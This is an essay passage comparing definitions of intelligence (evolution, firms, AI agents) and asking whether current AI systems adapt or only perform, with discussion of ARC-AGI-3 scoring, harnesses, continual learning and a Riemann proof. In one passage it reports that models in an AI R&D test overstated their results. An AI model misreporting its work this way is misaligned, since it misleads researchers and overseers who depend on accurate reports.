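Evolution can also have a high K, depending on the problem. Suppose an organism has 20 genes with two variants each, and one combination is best. Drawing combinations at random would take about a million tries on average to find it. If every right variant helps on its own, changing one gene at a time and keeping the improvements takes only 20 tries, which gives a K of 4.7. If nothing helps until all 20 are right, selection can't favor partial progress, so evolution does about as well as random search and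 K is about 0.

Evolution most clearly lacks a goal. Survival, the obvious candidate, is a poor measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter joke that if we measured success by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would have about a billion descendants after ten hours if its food lasted. Length of survival would not rank lineages either, because all living things probably share a common ancestor, which makes every surviving lineage the same age.

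### Firms

Firms have clearer goals than evolution, and they learn. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time total production doubled. If the first aircraft took 1,000 hours, the second would take 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. Firms also forget. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple found that American shipyards in the Second World War quickly lost what they had learned from production unless production continued.

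A firm can do things that none of its employees could do alone, such as designing, building and selling an aircraft. It can also gain a skill by hiring someone who already has it. Whether that counts as adaptation depends on who made the decision. If a manager hires a welder because the last batch of joints failed, it counts, because the manager is part of the firm and the firm has used its own experience. If an outside investor buys the firm and replaces the staff, the change comes from outside the firm, more like a user installing a better chess program on a computer.

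Firms gain much of their flexibility from letting workers solve problems on the spot, which resembles the delegated control that Bennett credits for the adaptability of living things. But firms also use a lot of resources. A firm of 10,000 people that solves a few more problems than one engineer ranks above the engineer by range, but far below by problems solved per working hour. If both were capped at 40 working hours in total, the firm could barely start work.

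### Which candidates each definition admits

The table shows whether each definition can give a candidate a meaningful place, which may be a low one.

| Definition | Individual animal | Ant colony | Slime mould | Firm | Evolving lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Yes | If it learns as a group | If habituation is enough | Yes | No |
| Universal intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone defines its actions and rewards |
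| Skill-acquisition efficiency | With tasks that suit it | If it learns as a group | If it learns | With tasks that suit it | If organisms count as its programs |
| Task inclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone defines its tasks |
| Parity with an educated adult | No | No | No | Mostly reflects its best staff | No |
| Cognitive light cone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it has a goal |
| Search efficiency (K) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

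These authors say little about moral standing. Chis-Ciure and Levin do not claim that the systems they measure are conscious. They point out that most tissues cannot use language to persuade us that they have an inner perspective, and that most or all of the mechanisms people cite as evidence of other minds also occur outside the brain. They think we should take the possibility of consciousness outside the brain seriously, to the extent that consciousness goes with these mechanisms. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* uses "radius of care" to mean the range of things an agent cares about, not how much care anyone owes it.

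## Whether present AI systems adapt or only perform

An AI company learns from experience as other firms do. It finds out where its latest model fails, collects new data and trains a better one for its customers. This improvement doesn't show that either model can learn. A restaurant can improve in the same way by replacing a cook who never learned anything. To decide whether AI systems adapt, we have to look at how they change and say whether we are ranking the model, the software that runs it or the company.

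### How an AI system changes

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. During training, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make better responses more likely. This is adaptation, because the model's earlier attempts lead to the changes. Developers normally freeze the weights before release.

A frozen model can still learn within a conversation. Suppose an office manager tells it in the morning that invoices from Norway go in the blue folder. It can file a Norwegian invoice correctly that afternoon, because it takes in the conversation so far each time it replies. In a new conversation the next day, it has to guess because it no longer has the instruction.

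The software around the model, which engineers call a *harness*, can prevent this loss by saving the rule in a file and adding the file to later conversations. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, a harness sets which tools a model can use, what it retains between requests and how it manages long conversations. The model, the harness and the saved files together make up a running *agent*. Developers can also let the weights keep changing while people use the model.

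| Change | Where it is stored | How long it lasts | What adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | Weights | Until the company replaces the model | The model, until training ends |
| Learning within a conversation | Text of the conversation | Until the conversation ends | The agent |
| Notes and tools | Files | Until someone deletes them | The agent |
| Updating weights in use | Weights | Until later updates overwrite it | The model |
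| Releasing a new model | A new set of weights | Until the next release | The company |

A system adapts if its answer to a problem depends on its past experience. The agent's answer about the Norwegian invoice does, so the agent adapts even though the weights of the model inside it are frozen. The same input always gives the same output, apart from random choices, but that doesn't show that the agent only performs, because it is also true of Wang's own system, NARS.

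Kriuk raises a different objection, that large models cover a huge range of tasks but cannot change their own structure. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does not become a decision tree when one would suit the problem better. This limit applies much less to an agent built on the model, which can write a decision tree as a program and run it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-6 Astra doing something similar in a maze game with guards. It wrote one program for finding its way, added another for combat and a third for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

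### Learning that stays in the weights

*Continual learning* means acquiring new skills or knowledge without losing the old. The main obstacle is that training on new material tends to overwrite what a network already knows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions it could previously answer. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training, but by 11 per cent when they updated only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts.

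Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) use a model as its own teacher in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. One copy of the model sees a worked demonstration of a new skill. A second copy attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its responses towards the first copy's. The model learned new skills better and forgot less than with ordinary training on the demonstrations, and it could learn several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. The researchers still chose the demonstrations and decided when to train, so the model had less control over its learning than a pupil who can ask questions.

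In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training a model while it worked on a single hard problem, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The model improved the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote graphics-chip programs that ran up to twice as fast as earlier ones. This is clearly adaptation, because the model's own failed attempts change its weights. But the method is designed to find one excellent solution, and the learning is not meant to carry over to other problems.

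Changing weights during use does not guarantee a high score either. In August 2025, a small network won a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 12.58 per cent. It learned by trial and error which actions would change the screen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its method as an informed search that might find a winning combination by chance.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player is not told the rules or what counts as winning and has to find out by acting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys. They also rejected pairs of games that were too alike, using a test related to Kolmogorov complexity. Two games probably had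 too much in common if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, paid more than 450 members of the public to play in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. As a group, people could therefore solve every game, but most individuals could not. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a paper by ARC Prize, reports that all ten players finished one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Its figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. Some players might have succeeded with more time, since the testers asked them to stop after about 20 minutes.

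The score for each level compares the system's actions with a human baseline, which is the median among the people who completed that level:

level score = (baseline actions / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent. The test stops a system that takes more than five times the human median number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last level is worth a third of the total score.

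In a LessWrong comment in *momom2's shortform*, momom2 complains that this method penalises any performance below the human level and hides any above it. Both points are largely right. Without the squaring, the system that took 20 actions would score 50 per cent. A level score can reach 115 per cent, but a game's score cannot exceed 100, so a system that takes half as many actions as the baseline on every level gets the same score as one that only matches the baseline.

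The extra 15 points can also make up for a weak level. Suppose a system scores 115 per cent on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes 59 actions on the last, where the baseline is 50. It scores 72 per cent on that level, and its weighted average is just over 100 per cent, which the cap reduces to 100. A system can therefore get a perfect score while missing the baseline on one level, so ARC Prize is not quite right that a perfect score means matching the baseline on every level.

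Action counts can show that a system outperforms humans, which the score cannot. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so these results put Astra well ahead of a typical player.

### What the adapted setup adds

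Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly after its launch in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. The figures for November come from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
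|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72 per cent for Fable 5.2, presumably in an adapted setup.

Both setups use the same frozen weights but keep different information from earlier moves. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. Astra's notes were dense and precise, in a shorthand it developed during play, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

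OpenAI had argued for this change in July. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest part of the conversation, which made it hard for the model to learn over time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard method, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

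The standard setup works well for comparing models with one another. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing them with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. A person who had to rely on written notes after every move would probably do much worse too. The adapted score measures the agent and not the model alone, but the agent is also what customers use.

Some harnesses add much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games by itself and 95.35 per cent with this harness. People supplied the method of investigation, but the model still had to discover each game's rules.

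Human help of this kind does not always carry over to new games. In an earlier test, another harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that the harness designers had solved part of the problem themselves.

### What the action count leaves out

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A system can think for an hour, run a thousand simulations and then press one key, and the test counts one action. The count makes sense as a measure of how much experience a system needs, but it leaves out computation.

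ARC Prize published the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on 55 games that are not public. The table shows three of the six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra did far better in the adapted setup with no extra reasoning than in the standard setup with maximum reasoning, so memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. More reasoning made the whole test cheaper in these runs, probably because a system that plans ahead makes fewer moves and so processes the game's history fewer times.

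The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. People received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. If every player had been limited to $20 a game, people would almost certainly have beaten Astra at September's prices. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. That figure is less useful for comparison, because the price of running a model also covers chips, buildings and profit.

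The action count also leaves out what a system learned before the game began. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, as probably happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. The private games were deliberately made different from the public ones to make such training less useful. But companies have not published how many similar games their models practised on, so we can't tell how much of the rise since March comes from a better ability to learn and how much from better preparation.

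ARC Prize says that Astra surpassed people in action efficiency but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Gary Marcus was impressed that Astra built explicit models of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust that ability is.

### A new method and some easy questions

Inventing a method is more open-ended than finishing a game. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5's produced 2 per cent, although the models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models also overstated their results.

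The models made little use of the feedback from their experiments, which is evidence of weak adaptation. It is not evidence that they adapt less well than most people, because they were compared with a successful invention by specialists that most people, and probably most AI researchers, would not have matched in the same test. Stronger models have come out since, and two of them did better, though they still did not fully solve the task. Newer models are difficult to test because the human method is now public. These two already knew about it, so their results reflect knowledge as well as invention.

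Google researchers looked for weaknesses in models using questions that people find easy. They built the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) from ones that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when an answer counted only if the model was consistently right over repeated tries and close variants of the question.

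Occasional slips would explain part of that drop. Someone who is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, will answer correctly five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time, so a fair comparison would put people through the same repetitions. But slips do not explain why 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, or why extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. These patterns point to a lasting gap in visual skill. The exam is weak evidence about adaptation because it does not measure whether a model can learn to see better.

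### What the Riemann proof shows

No one had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct.

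The proof shows skill beyond that of any human so far. Nobody had the proof before, so Claude could not have memorised it from its training data. There are also far too many possible arguments for Claude to have found the proof by trying them at random, so something had to guide the search. The guidance could have come from mathematical knowledge already in the weights, from Alpöge, or from what Claude learned from failed attempts along the way. Only the last of these would be adaptation by Claude during the project.

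The finished proof does not show how much Claude and Alpöge each contributed. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Long projects of this kind usually involve many dead ends, so Claude very likely used the results of earlier attempts, but this is an inference from how such work normally goes.

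Researchers could measure the adaptation by giving the same agent a related open problem twice, once with its notes from the first project and once without them, starting from the same weights each time. If it needed 100 hours without the notes and 60 with them, what it learned from the first project would have saved it 40 hours. If the notes made no difference, the achievement would be due more to skill the agent already had.

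Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof as a team, so it is direct evidence about the team and less direct evidence about Claude. It is even less direct evidence for comparing Claude with a mathematician working alone, who did not have Claude's help.

### Above or below humans

On games like these, the best current agents are ahead of humans. The clearest evidence is action efficiency, since GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as people who had completed the same levels. Even the best models of November 2026 scored less than 100 per cent in the standard setup, but that is weak evidence for placing them below humans, because most individual people would also score less than 100 per cent.

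Universal intelligence does not count computation against a machine. Q-learning tied with people on a simplified test of universal intelligence, and an agent that can write and run programs could write Q-learning, or something better, and use it to choose moves. This is a strong argument that such an agent would at least match people in simple environments, which carry most of the weight. Someone who wanted to rank people higher could choose a reference machine that gives more weight to environments like the physical world. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The human lead in physical tasks may also be shrinking. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 could control robots in tasks it had not been explicitly trained for, including unscrewing a bottle cap.

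Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency counts preparation, so it could rank the same agent above or below a person. Suppose the solution to a game is 100 bits long. A person starts with 50 of those bits, receives 100 bits of relevant experience during play and has to bridge a gap of 20 missing bits. At full skill, the person scores 20 / (50 + 100), or 0.13. An agent that starts with the same 50 bits and needs only half as much experience scores 20 / (50 + 50), or 0.20. If its developers had trained it on similar games, it might start with 90 bits, which leaves at most 10 missing. Its score would then be at most 10 / (90 + 50), or 0.07, even though the agent plays equally well with or without that training.

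By Wang's definition, the frozen model alone ranks last because it has stopped learning. The running agent is a much better candidate, since it can work out an unfamiliar game in few moves and takes questions about almost anything. But people go on learning for decades without anyone deciding what to save, while an agent depends on its notes and on how much text it can take in at once. Wang's rule ranks one system above another only if everything else is equal, and it leaves people and agents unranked because they differ in most other respects.

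Bennett's rule also leaves people and present AI systems unranked, because each completes tasks that the other does not. An AI agent can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the best models still fail some questions that people find easy. Success can also depend on the person judging it. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty identifying what the user wanted. If the task includes satisfying the user, Astra can fail it despite doing brilliant work.

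Of the definitions, parity with an educated adult is the most likely to give different answers for the model and the agent. Earlier models scored zero for memory storage, and any frozen model will forget today's filing rule by tomorrow unless something saves it. An agent that writes the rule down can still follow it next month. People also keep diaries and look things up. A psychologist testing someone's memory wouldn't allow notes, but an employer would be happy for both the person and the agent to use them.
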